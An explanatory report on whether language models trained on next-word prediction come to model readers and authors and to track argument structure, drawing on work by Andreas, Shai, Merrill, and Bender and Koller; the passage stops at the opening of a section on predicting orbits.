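# Whether next-word prediction can produce a theory of mind and the structure of a long argument

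## Next-word prediction and what it would mean to model a reader

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the words that could come next in a text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, and today's common chatbots and writing assistants are built on models trained this way. These systems write essays, briefs and letters that argue for a position over many pages. A person who does this well understands how the argument's claims relate to each other and has a sense of what the reader already knows, believes and wants. Researchers disagree about whether a network that learns to predict the next word acquires either of these abilities.

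Consider a letter that begins like this:

> The town should replace the lead pipes under Mill Street this year. Tests in March found lead above the legal limit in 40 of the street's 60 houses. The waterworks already adds orthophosphate,

The text breaks off at the comma. If the letter is for a local newspaper, the next words probably explain the term, as in "a chemical that coats the inside of a pipe". If it is for the engineers at the waterworks, the writer skips the definition and states the complaint, such as "but at a dose too low for pipes this old". The reader cannot be identified from the three sentences alone, so a good predictor has to use other clues on the page, such as a masthead, a form of address or the vocabulary of an earlier paragraph. A system that does this well may have learned something about readers and what an explanation does for them, or it may have learned only that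 some strings of words tend to follow others in newspapers.

### What the training rewards

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on the tokens so far. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write, the system picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and computes again.

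During training the text already exists, so the true next token is there to check against. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

loss at position *t* = −log *p*(token *t*+1 | tokens 1 to *t*)

In the example, the loss is 0.82 (in natural logarithms) if "all" comes next and 2.53 if "that" does. Training averages the loss over all positions and adjusts the network's weights step by step to lower the average. The losses over a whole document add up to the negative logarithm of the document's probability, so a link between a claim on page one and a reply on page nine affects the total, as long as both fit into the text the model processes at once.

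Some invented numbers for the Mill Street letter show what this encourages. Suppose that a definition follows "orthophosphate," in 70% of the training texts that reach this point, and treat the choice as a single step. A model that cannot tell the cases apart does best by giving the definition a probability of 0.7, for an average loss of 0.61. A model that can tell them apart from the earlier text, and gives the right continuation a probability of 0.95 each time, has a loss of 0.05. Any information about the audience that the model can get from the context therefore helps it lower its loss. But the loss depends only on the probability given to the token, not on how the network arrived at it, whether the argument is sound or whether the reader is convinced. If a source typically argues badly, the model lowers its loss by predicting a bad argument.

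### Pretraining and post-training

Developers call this first and largest stage pretraining, and they call a model that has had no other training a base model. Base models often respond oddly in conversation. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) reproduce an example from early work with GPT, OpenAI's series of language models. Given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences", the model produced, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a plausible prediction, since such a request may well appear in a list of similar ones, but it is useless as a reply to a person.

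Post-training turns such a predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with instruction tuning, which keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on good responses to instructions. Preference training changes the objective as well. People, or models used in their place, compare two responses to the same prompt, and the training makes the preferred one more likely. Unlike plain prediction of existing text, this lets the model learn from a reader's judgement of the text.

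Today's assistants have had both pretraining and post-training. When one of them defines orthophosphate for a newcomer but not for an engineer, the habit may come from pretraining, from the example responses, or from raters who liked clear answers. Attributing the ability to next-word prediction therefore requires evidence from base models, from snapshots taken during pretraining, or from the same model before and after post-training. *Large Language Models* (van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2023) leaves post-training out of its discussion because models seem to learn most of their capabilities earlier. That may be right in general, but it is risky here because *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) compared models before and after post-training and found that it shifts performance on tests of belief attribution.

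The line between the stages has also blurred. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents how six open models were made at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team pretrained four of them on 22 trillion tokens, and its pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for that stage, some in the form of instructions and responses. A middle stage, still next-token prediction, added more instruction-following text and records of AI agents at work. A "base" model is therefore no longer one trained only on what people happened to write. The team pretrained on stretches of 8,192 tokens, roughly 6,000 English words, and lengthened them to 512,000 tokens only in the middle stage, so no prediction in the first stage could draw on a claim made fifty pages earlier in a long argument.

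### Theory of mind and the false belief task

Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain, predict or influence behaviour. The classic test is the false belief task. In the version that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner gave to children in the early 1980s, a boy called Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is out playing, his mother moves the chocolate to a green cupboard. The children were asked where Maxi would look for it when he came home. The correct answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi does not know about the move. Kouwenhoven and colleagues recount that none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed there, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds.

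A child who always names the first cupboard would pass this test without thinking about Maxi. The true-belief control therefore has Maxi stay in the kitchen and watch his mother move the chocolate, which makes the green cupboard the right answer. A child can be right in both versions only by giving an answer that depends on what Maxi saw.

For language models, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used a set of 192 passages built on this plan. There are twelve stories in sixteen versions each. The versions vary whether the character is present for the move, whether the last sentence names a belief ("John thinks the book is in the…") or describes an action ("John looks for the book in the…"), which location the story mentions first, and which it mentions last. The last two variations guard against a model that simply favours the first or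 the latest place named. The model need not answer a question, which makes the test usable on base models. The researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the two places as the next word:

log odds = log *p*(original place) − log *p*(new place)

The value should be positive if John was away and negative if he watched. People also make mistakes on this task. Of the 613 participants, who each completed one passage, about 83% were right.

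Van Dijk and colleagues point out that a language model takes a theory-of-mind test only through words, so when it passes, it is hard to separate skill with language from skill with minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined the internals of a model that passes and found components that track when a representation does not match the present state of the world, whether or not the representation is somebody's belief.

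### Character, author and reader

Maxi is a character in a story, but a text also involves the minds of its author and its reader. If the Mill Street letter included the sentence "The mayor thinks the pipes are copper," the mayor would be a character whose belief the letter treats as false. The author believes the pipes are lead and wants them replaced. If the letter appears in the newspaper, the reader may have no view about the pipes and has probably never heard of orthophosphate. A model could keep track of what any one of these people believes without keeping track of what the other two believe.

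Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that models sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author and of the characters in it. Readers are harder to model because they mostly leave no words in the text. The text reflects only the author's picture of them, through what the author explains, what the author takes for granted and which objections the author answers. The false belief task usually tests reasoning about characters only, so a high score is at best indirect evidence that a model can represent readers.

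Who the reader is also depends on the model. For a base model, the reader is whoever the text implies, who may not exist, while an assistant's reader is the user, a real person who has normally written part of the text. A user who asks "what is that stuff they put in the water for the pipes?" has revealed a good deal about what needs explaining, so an assistant can learn about this reader in much the way it would learn about an author. An assistant can also write for both kinds of reader at once. If a chemist asks for a letter to send to a newspaper, the reply has to suit both the chemist and the newspaper's less expert readers.

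In this report, a *reader model* is any internal state of a language model that carries information about what its reader knows, believes or wants and that shapes what the model writes. This definition does not require consciousness or a component that handles only readers.

### The parts of an argument

Argument structure, the other thing a long argument needs, consists of the relations of support, qualification, objection and reply among the claims of a text. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin set out a widely used scheme for it in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Here is the Mill Street case again, in four sentences:

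> The town should almost certainly replace the lead pipes under Mill Street this year. Tests in March found lead above the legal limit in 40 of the street's 60 houses. A town has a duty to remove a known source of poison from its drinking water. The case would fail if the lead came from the householders' own taps.

The first sentence contains the claim, and "almost certainly" is its qualification, the strength with which the author puts it forward. The test results are the grounds. The sentence about duty is the warrant, the general principle that licenses the step from grounds to claim. The last sentence is a rebuttal in Toulmin's sense, a condition under which the step would no longer hold. (Toulmin also has a sixth part, backing, which is whatever supports the warrant.)

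A text can have the wording of these parts without the logical relations between them. "The case would fail if the tests had taken place in April" looks like a rebuttal, but a test in April would have supported the claim equally well, so the sentence doesn't identify a real exception. A writer who knows only how rebuttals usually sound might produce it. Which parts to include also depends on the reader. Writers often leave out the warrant, which works only if the reader already accepts it. A rebuttal is worth including mainly if the reader is likely to think of it.

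### Reading a network and intervening in it

A model of the reader and a stock of phrases may produce the same words, so output alone often does not show which one a network uses. Researchers therefore also examine the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. They train simple classifiers, called probes, to predict properties from these numbers, such as whether a word is a noun. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how this work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and catalogued a great deal of information that activations contain.

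A powerful probe may succeed by memorising its training examples. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes one check, which is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does. The deeper difficulty is that the probe and the network are separate systems, so the probe's success shows that the information can be extracted, but not that the network uses it. Testing whether the network uses it takes a causal intervention, in which researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts.

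Andreas used both methods on a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 articles. Each article came from one of three kinds of author: the first believed a set of propositions A, the second believed a different set B, and the third believed both. A small language model learned to predict the text without author labels. A probe on its activations at the fifth token then identified the kind of author in 98% of new articles. To test whether changing this information would change the writing, Andreas set the model's starting state to its average over articles by the first kind of author, and 89% of what it generated fitted that kind. Real text is far less tidy than this closed world with three kinds of author.

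In other cases the two methods give different results. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) studied BERT, an older model that predicts words from the context on both sides. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, where always giving the more common answer would score 59%. The researchers then erased from BERT's final representations every direction that such probes could use, and word-prediction accuracy stayed at 94%. When they did the same with broad parts of speech, which a probe could read with 92% accuracy, word-prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 90%. BERT was therefore not using the phrase boundaries that the probe found in its final representations, though the researchers suggest it may have used them in an earlier layer.

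More recent models show the same gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that predicts whether a statement is true and split its input into smaller features. Only about 12% of the features that mattered most to the probe were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing the shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. Conversely, a probe's failure to find information is weak evidence that the network lacks it. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of vision models that count objects, changing some middle-layer activations altered the count even though probes could recover little from those activations.

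In the Mill Street letter, a probe might find that activations just before the comma carry information about whether the implied reader knows any water chemistry. If researchers then changed that information from "layman" to "engineer" without changing the text, the model should become less likely to define orthophosphate. A crude switch that turns definitions on and off could also explain this result. That explanation would be less plausible if the same intervention also led the model to drop a warrant that engineers take for granted and to answer an engineer's objection instead of a householder's.

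## The case that predicting text requires modelling writers and readers

In March 2023, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, interviewed Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. According to the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and puzzling clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and is about to say the culprit's name. A predictor with only the information that the next word is a name has to spread its probability over the whole cast. To do better, it has to use the clues. Sutskever concluded that a network that gets better at predicting such words also gets better at understanding the text.

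Sutskever meant this to cover people as well as plots. He told Huang that text is "a projection of the world" and that a network that predicts it well learns about people's "hopes, dreams and motivations". His reason, given in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, was that what people do comes from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, and "all of those could be deduced from next-token prediction". Saying that a language model "just" predicts the next word does not rebut this, because it describes the task, not how the network performs it. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) also reject the "just" in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, although part of their case rests on post-training, which Sutskever's claim does not need.

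The novel also has a reader, whom Sutskever did not mention. Detective writers plant false clues and tend to choose a culprit the reader will not suspect, so the culprit's name depends partly on what the author expects the reader to think by the last page. A predictor that had learned this pattern could give the obvious suspect a lower probability without solving the crime.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call Sutskever's intuition natural but not formal. They are among several researchers who have tried to make such intuitions exact.

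### Inferring the author

Andreas's claim C1 is that models sometimes partly represent the minds of a text's author and characters. Claim C2 is that these representations, once formed, are causally linked to the model's predictions. If C2 is right, they would affect the generated text the way a person's state of mind affects what that person says.

The argument for expecting this starts from how text comes about. Andreas borrows the belief-desire-intention model from the philosopher Michael Bratman and describes a collection of texts as the result of three random draws (∼ means "drawn from"):

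(*B*, *D*) ∼ *p*(*B*, *D*)

*I* ∼ *p*(*I* | *B*, *D*)

*U* ∼ *p*(*U* | *I*)

The first line picks an author with beliefs *B* and desires *D*. The author then forms a communicative intention *I*, an effect to produce in a reader, and writes the text *U* to carry it out. In the Mill Street letter, the author believes that the pipes are lead, wants the town to replace them, intends to alarm the reader with the March tests, and writes the sentence about the 60 houses. Andreas concedes that this is a simplification, since people write some texts with no particular intention and machines produce others.

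Training shows the model only *U*. The rest is latent, meaning that it shapes the text without appearing in it. Probability theory nevertheless links the two. For any latent variable *z*,

*p*(next word | text so far) = Σ *p*(*z* | text so far) × *p*(next word | text so far, *z*)

where the sum runs over the possible values of *z*. If *z* is the author's opinion, the first factor is an inference about the author and the second is a prediction of what an author with that opinion would write. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone in the training data believes this of a root vegetable, so a plausible continuation takes some idea of what else such a person would believe.

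Andreas's toy encyclopedia has three types of author and is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose that sets A and B each contain ten propositions, with no overlap, and that the three types are equally common. A-type authors believe the propositions in set A, B-type authors those in set B, and O-type authors all twenty. Each author writes by picking at random from what they believe, with repeats allowed. Suppose also that an article opens with five propositions from set A.

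A B-type author cannot have written it. An A-type author had a 1 in 10 chance of picking each of the five propositions and an O-type author had a 1 in 20 chance, so the odds of an A-type author against an O-type are

(1/10)⁵ ÷ (1/20)⁵ = 2⁵ = 32 to 1

This makes the probability of an A-type author 32/33. Such an author is certain to pick from A again, and an O-type author will do so half the time, so the probability that the next proposition comes from A is

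(32/33) × 1 + (1/33) × 1/2 ≈ 98.5%

A predictor that ignores authorship assigns each set a probability of 50%, because the encyclopedia as a whole draws equally on both. Its average loss when predicting which set comes next is 0.69, compared with 0.08 for the predictor that infers the author.

A cruder predictor that expected more of the same would do about as well up to this point, but not if the sixth proposition is from set B. Only an O-type author could have written that article, so the correct probability that the next proposition is from set A drops at once to 50%. The cruder predictor, copying the proportions so far, would give 5/6, or 83%.

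Andreas's probe is 98% accurate at the fifth token. If each token is one proposition and the two sets are equal in size, no observer could do better, because one O-type article in sixteen happens to draw its first five propositions from a single set, and those articles make up about 2% of the encyclopedia. The network's own articles also fell into the three types in roughly the right proportions: 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type and 36% only an O-type. These articles contradict each other, so Andreas does not credit the network as a whole with any beliefs, only with the ability to continue an article as a particular kind of believer would.

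Product reviews are a similar natural case, since reviewers disagree with each other but each review usually takes one side. In 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. Andreas recounts that one of its 4,096 units predicted whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy, although the training had not included star ratings. When the researchers fixed that unit at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote praise or complaints accordingly. Sutskever told Huang that this "sentiment neuron" was a precursor of the first GPT and that it supported his belief that good prediction uncovers "the secrets in the data". The result is good evidence for C2, because changing the unit changed the writing, but weaker evidence about minds, because favourability is a feature of a review's wording as much as of its writer's purpose.

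Andreas's evidence about desires comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. A model answered about 38% of them truthfully with a standard prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. Neither of the last two prompts contained facts about the test questions, so the most likely explanation is that they changed what kind of speaker the model was predicting. The model still got 42% of the questions wrong with the Professor Smith prompt.

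### From the author to the reader

Andreas's three equations do not include a reader. The argument can be extended to include one, though this goes beyond what Andreas claims. Authors choose their words for a reader, so their idea of that reader shapes the text without appearing in it. This idea is therefore a latent variable in the same sense as the author's opinions, and inferring it helps predict the text.

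The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of how a listener affects what a speaker says. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975) he proposed, among other maxims, that speakers give as much relevant information as they can without saying too much. Noah Goodman and Michael Frank's rational speech act model turns this into mathematics. The following two lines adapt the version in Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, by adding a particular reader *r*:

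information(*u*) = log *L*(*w* | *u*, *r*) − log *L*(*w* | *r*)

*p*(*u* | *w*, *r*) ∝ exp(α × information(*u*) − cost(*u*))

Here *w* is what the author wants to convey and *u* is a possible wording. *L* is the probability the reader gives to *w*; the first *L* is its value after reading *u*, and the second is its value before. The author prefers wordings that raise this probability and take little effort, which is usually measured by length. The number α sets how much being informative matters.

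The Mill Street letter is again the example, with invented numbers and α = 1. The author wants the reader to understand that the waterworks adds a chemical that coats the pipes. A newspaper reader who sees only the word "orthophosphate" gives this meaning a probability of 2%, which a definition raises to 90%. An engineer gives it 95% either way. If the definition has a cost of 2, the formula predicts that the author will include it 86% of the time for the newspaper and 12% for the engineers.

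A predictor can also infer the intended reader from the text. If it starts with even odds between the two audiences and then sees the definition, it should assign 88% probability to the newspaper audience and expect an explanation of the next technical term. The parts of an argument also give evidence about its intended readers. An author who stops to argue that a town has a duty to provide safe water probably thinks some readers might doubt it, and those readers may need answers to other objections too.

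In this way, a predictor can learn the author's picture of the reader, including the author's mistakes about the reader. If chemists habitually overestimate what the public knows, a model that predicts chemists perfectly will write text that the public can't follow. Texts that include readers' replies, such as online discussions and newspaper letters pages, offer a correction, because predicting a reply taksome estimate of how the reader understood the first text.

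### What follows from what

A long argument also depends on logical relations between its claims. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", so an author who avoids redundancy will rarely write the second straight after the first. The probabilities of sentence pairs should therefore contain information about entailment, and Merrill and colleagues worked out how to extract it in 2022.

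Their simplest case is an author who picks true sentences at random. After writing *x*, this author is exactly as likely to write *y* as to repeat *x* if *x* entails *y*, and not otherwise. For an author who follows the speech act formula above, the test is

*p*(*x*, then *y*) / *p*(*x*, then stop) = *p*(*y*, then *y*) / *p*(*y*, then stop)

The left side compares writing *y* after *x* with ending the text after *x*. If *x* entails *y*, the second sentence gives the reader no information, so only the effort of writing it matters. The right side makes the same comparison after a first *y*, where repeating *y* is also uninformative and takes the same effort. The two sides are therefore equal. The 2022 paper presented equality as proof of entailment, but according to an erratum, some rare pairs of nearly contradictory sentences can also produce it.

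The result applies to an ideal model, and the paper expresses doubt that real ones would come close. Running the test on four-word sentences by counting alone would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly the amount of text used to train GPT-3. Ten-word sentences would take ten million times as much. A language model can generalise beyond counts, but the test needs an accurate probability for the same sentence twice in a row. People rarely write that, so errors in that probability have little effect on the training loss.

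Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to the largest version of Llama 2. On four broad collections of sentence pairs, the test distinguished entailment from non-entailment better than chance and better than a baseline that used only sentence length. It generally worked better on models that predicted text more accurately. Its performance also rose across training snapshots of one base model, Pythia-12b, with a sharp increase on three of the collections at around a billion tokens.

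But the test worked in reverse, because the models gave entailed sentences a higher probability than the theory predicted. To find out why, the researchers searched books, news, reviews and other texts for sentences entailed by the five before them. Depending on the source, these made up between 0.24% and 1.9% of the sentences checked. The researchers estimated that writers who avoid redundancy would produce fewer than one in 20,000. About 44% of the cases were repetitions and 36% were summaries or conclusions. One Wikipedia article, for example, lists what a prehistoric animal called *Glaucosaurus* cannot have been and then concludes what it probably was.

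Real authors state that conclusion because a reader may not have worked it out, and they do so all the time in long arguments. An ideally concise author would leave it to the reader. Merrill, Wu and colleagues sketch a revised theory in which an explanation makes the conclusion after it easier to process, so stating it takes less effort. This could explain the reversal in general, but not why the original test worked better on sentences that depended on "and" and "or".

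The 2024 results therefore support the claim that a model learns something about entailment by learning to predict text, but they count against the specific account of authors behind the 2022 theorem. Some of the effect may also come from word overlap, because an entailed sentence often shares words with the one before it and language models tend to assign higher probability to words that have just appeared.

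### Keeping track of a hidden process

Sentence probabilities are a model's output. Shai and colleagues looked inside networks, using artificial data for which they could calculate exactly what an ideal predictor would believe. Each data set came from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits a token at every move. An ideal observer who knows the rules but sees only the tokens updates its beliefs by

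new belief in *s*′ = Σ belief in *s* × *p*(token, *s*′ | *s*) ÷ *p*(token)

where the sum runs over the states *s* that the process could have been in.

One of their examples is a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is randomly 0 or 1. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees a 1 should think it twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random token, because the random token is 1 only half the time. Sometimes two different states of belief lead to the same prediction. Both at the very start and after the sequence 1, 0, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 0 in both cases, the token after 1, 0, 0 must be 1, whereas the token after a single 0 is 1 with probability two-thirds. A network that merged the two situations because they led to the same prediction would therefore do worse one step later.

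Training on the next word can therefore reward a model for having information about text that comes much later. A concession on page two of an essay may not affect the next sentence but still make a particular reply on page nine much more likely. To predict that reply well, the model has to retain the concession or be able to recover it.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on such data. In one experiment, the ideal observer's possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. A linear map from the network's activations reproduced the fractal, but not when the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input. A second process had 36 distinct belief states, many of which called for the same next-token prediction. The network trained on it still represented distinctions that it did not need for the next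 token. Distances between its representations matched the distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than the distances between next-token predictions (0.31).

The paper applies the same idea to people, suggesting that if the training data contain many kinds of user, a model has to work out from the context both which kind it is dealing with and that user's current state. In a follow-up, *Transformers Learn Factored Representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found that when a hidden process consists of independent parts, transformers represent each part separately. When the parts are not independent, the networks still begin with a less accurate version that separates them, and refine it later. An author's beliefs and the author's picture of the reader are not independent, but a model might start by treating them as if they were.

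These experiments used three to five hidden states and, in the 2024 paper, two or three tokens, and they did not test whether the networks used the beliefs they encoded. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to real language. An existing model wrote 400,000 short passages while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions, changing direction about every 20 tokens according to a fixed rule. A small transformer then learned to predict these passages from scratch. A probe on its activations identified the current direction 58% of the time. An ideal observer with full access to the first model and the rule would be right 76% of the time, and random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. For another transformer, trained on text with a different switching rule, the figure was still 52% on the same passages. Most of the success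 therefore came from recognising the eight directions in the wording, and knowledge of the rule added only a little.

Researchers don't set the hidden variables in ordinary text, so those who study existing models have to find them first. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the model Gemma-2-9B and found 13 groups of features that might encode beliefs in this way. In five of them, the combined position of the features predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of the three random control groups showed this. Only one of the five also had support from a causal intervention. It seems to distinguish first-, second- and third-person writing, although the second-person part, the one closest to addressing a reader, was unreliable. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of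 Beliefs*, mapped how base models represent their beliefs about numerical data and left natural language as an open problem.

### Ideal and trained predictors

The formula for the next word holds for every latent variable. This proves that a predictor that matched the true distribution of text exactly would give the same probabilities as one that inferred the author's beliefs and picture of the reader and predicted accordingly. However, the predictions need to reflect only those differences in beliefs and intended readers that affect the text. If authors wrote in exactly the same way for chemists and for plumbers, an ideal predictor would not need to distinguish the two audiences.

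The proof is about the predictor's behaviour and does not establish what happens inside it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any function of the text so far that predicts the rest as well as the whole text would. Such a summary need not have a part that stands for an author or a reader. In the toy encyclopedia, a count of how many propositions have come from each set is enough. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same data, so a description in terms of beliefs and readers is never the only one that fits. This is why C2 matters to Andreas's case, and why supporting it requires interventions on a network.

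The proof also doesn't show that a trained network comes close to the ideal. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) lists the conditions under which it should: enough data, a sufficiently expressive network and effective optimisation. Andreas doubts that these conditions always hold. Systems that learn latent variables without labels often settle on the wrong values, and a network that does a fixed amount of computation per token cannot carry out the open-ended search that planning may require. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sutskever called the ability of language models to generalise "inadequate" and speculated that later training or poorly chosen data might be the cause.

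His own example shows how weak the incentive can be. With six equally likely suspects, a predictor that has not solved the crime has a loss of 1.79 on the culprit's name, while one that has solved it has a loss close to zero. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, the difference is about 0.00002 per token. Training does reward the network for solving the mystery, but nearly all of the available reward comes from predicting the other 99,999 tokens, many of which it can predict by simpler methods.

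## The case that text can be predicted without modelling anyone

The simplest text predictors don't represent an author or a reader. An n-gram model, the standard kind before neural networks, predicts the next word from the last few words, usually no more than five, using counts of what followed them in its training text. Today's networks predict far better and use much more of the context, but they still learn from which words follow which. Some researchers conclude that these networks can also predict text without representing anyone's mind.

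### The octopus

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published *Climbing Towards NLU* (natural language understanding). Bender told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the paper grew out of endless arguments on Twitter with people who insisted that language models understand. She said Koller thought a peer-reviewed paper would end the arguments, but it did not.

The paper imagines two people, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages in English through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at noticing patterns in the messages. One day it cuts B off and starts answering A in B's place, which may work while the conversation stays routine. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it, or writes that a bear is attacking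 and asks for advice, mentioning two sticks within reach. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail, because it has never connected the words "coconut" and "bear" with the things they refer to.

Bender and Koller's story rests on a distinction between the form of language, its marks and sounds, and its meaning, which involves what speakers are trying to bring about in the world outside the text. They argue that a system cannot learn meaning from training text because the text contains only form. When they tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI system, it mostly failed to produce coherent advice about the bear and could not do simple sums, and they argue that simple arithmetic is beyond any pure language model.

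The forecast about arithmetic failed the same year. Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen gave similar prompts to the much larger GPT-3, which got the sums right and, after some work on the prompt, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Michael thinks neither result settles much. A base model continues a prompt instead of answering it, so a poor answer may not reflect a lack of ability. GPT-3's better answer may have partly reproduced guidance from the National Park Service. Bender and Koller meant the bear only to illustrate what the octopus lacks. They predicted that some conversation would eventually expose it, and no number of successful conversations can refute that prediction.

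The best reply to the octopus argument is that the octopus has followed only one correspondence, whereas the K2-Horizon models were pretrained on 22 trillion tokens. Text on that scale includes bear-safety leaflets, engineering manuals and quarrels between people who misunderstood each other. Van Dijk and colleagues argue that web text contains a great deal of "hidden" linguistic information, which networks partly reconstruct without being explicitly trained to. This reply works well if the argument is read as a forecast of what text-trained systems will get wrong. It does not refute the claim about meaning, because anyone who defines meaning as a link to things outside the text can accept all of it and still say that the link is missing.

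A model of the reader, however, doesn't need such a link. It needs only the information about the reader that shapes the writing. The octopus is well placed to get this because, although it has never seen a coconut, it has read everything A sent to B, including A's responses to B's answers. The thought experiment is therefore much better evidence that the octopus would be ignorant of the world than that it would be ignorant of A.

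### Coherence and the reader

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that text from a language model rests on no communicative intent, no model of the world and no "model of the reader's state of mind". The reason it gives is that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and that the machine is unable to share any. The paper calls such a system a stochastic parrot because it stitches words together by probability, without reference to meaning.

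They attribute the text's apparent coherence to its readers. People interpret each other by working out what the speaker believes and intends, and what knowledge they share. They do the same with a stranger's writing and, out of habit, with a machine's. For example, someone who reads the false rebuttal in the Mill Street letter, "The case would fail if the tests had taken place in April", may assume that the author has a reason and think of one, perhaps that the waterworks flushes its pipes every spring. The letter then seems to contain a real exception, but the reader has invented it.

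This is a sound warning about evidence. If an essay seems to hang together, or to have been written with its reader in mind, we can infer little from that impression about the system that produced it. The 2021 argument is weaker on whether the system models readers. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, a sympathetic line-by-line reading of the passage, grants that much of the training data is people sharing thoughts with a listener, but replies that the data preserve the surface of that activity and not the intent underneath. Yet intentions affect which words people choose, and Andreas argues, in the case of modelling authors, that a predictor does better if it recovers such hidden causes. Bender, Gebru and colleagues provide a premise for extending that argument to readers when they say that people writing for a distant audience use the same abilities as in conversation, where speakers model each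 other's mental states.

Salvaggio finds the denial about the reader the hardest of the three to accept, because companies now use human feedback to calibrate their models to an imagined reader. The example text in the 2021 paper comes from GPT-3, a base model trained without that feedback, but a listener does play a part in training today's assistants. Salvaggio still does not think that a model imagines anyone when it produces text.

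The authors have mostly kept their position since. Bender told *Quanta Magazine* that the field's shift towards chatbots as complete solutions was "a dead end". The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* quotes a lecture in which Bender said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". Taken literally, this would mean that models do no better than guessing, but researchers have found that they do better. In the same *Quanta* article, Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, recalls that he tried to expose GPT-3 as "a party trick" with logic questions and had to admit to colleagues that it was much more than that. Bender's remark is easier to defend as a point about the training objective, which rewards likely words whether or not they are true.

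Critics often ask whether people are stochastic parrots too. Bender (2024), in slides for a talk, calls the question dehumanising, since those who ask it surely experience their own agency in speaking and are casting doubt on someone else's. This defends people but leaves open what a network can represent. Margaret Mitchell (2026), who co-wrote the stochastic parrots paper, interprets the metaphor more narrowly in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot 🦜*, as a name for the error of inferring intelligence from fluent language. Koller (2026), in *LLMs for language and reasoning*, the abstract of a lecture, still maintains that the way developers train these models cannot in principle lead to human-level understanding of language. The qualification "human-level" leaves room for some lesser understanding, which the 2020 paper did not.

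### Predicting orbits without gravity

Someone who doubts that language models represent their readers only needs to show that a system can predict something well without learning what produces it. Planetary motion offers a clean test. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be next week. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same law applies to falling apples and the tides.

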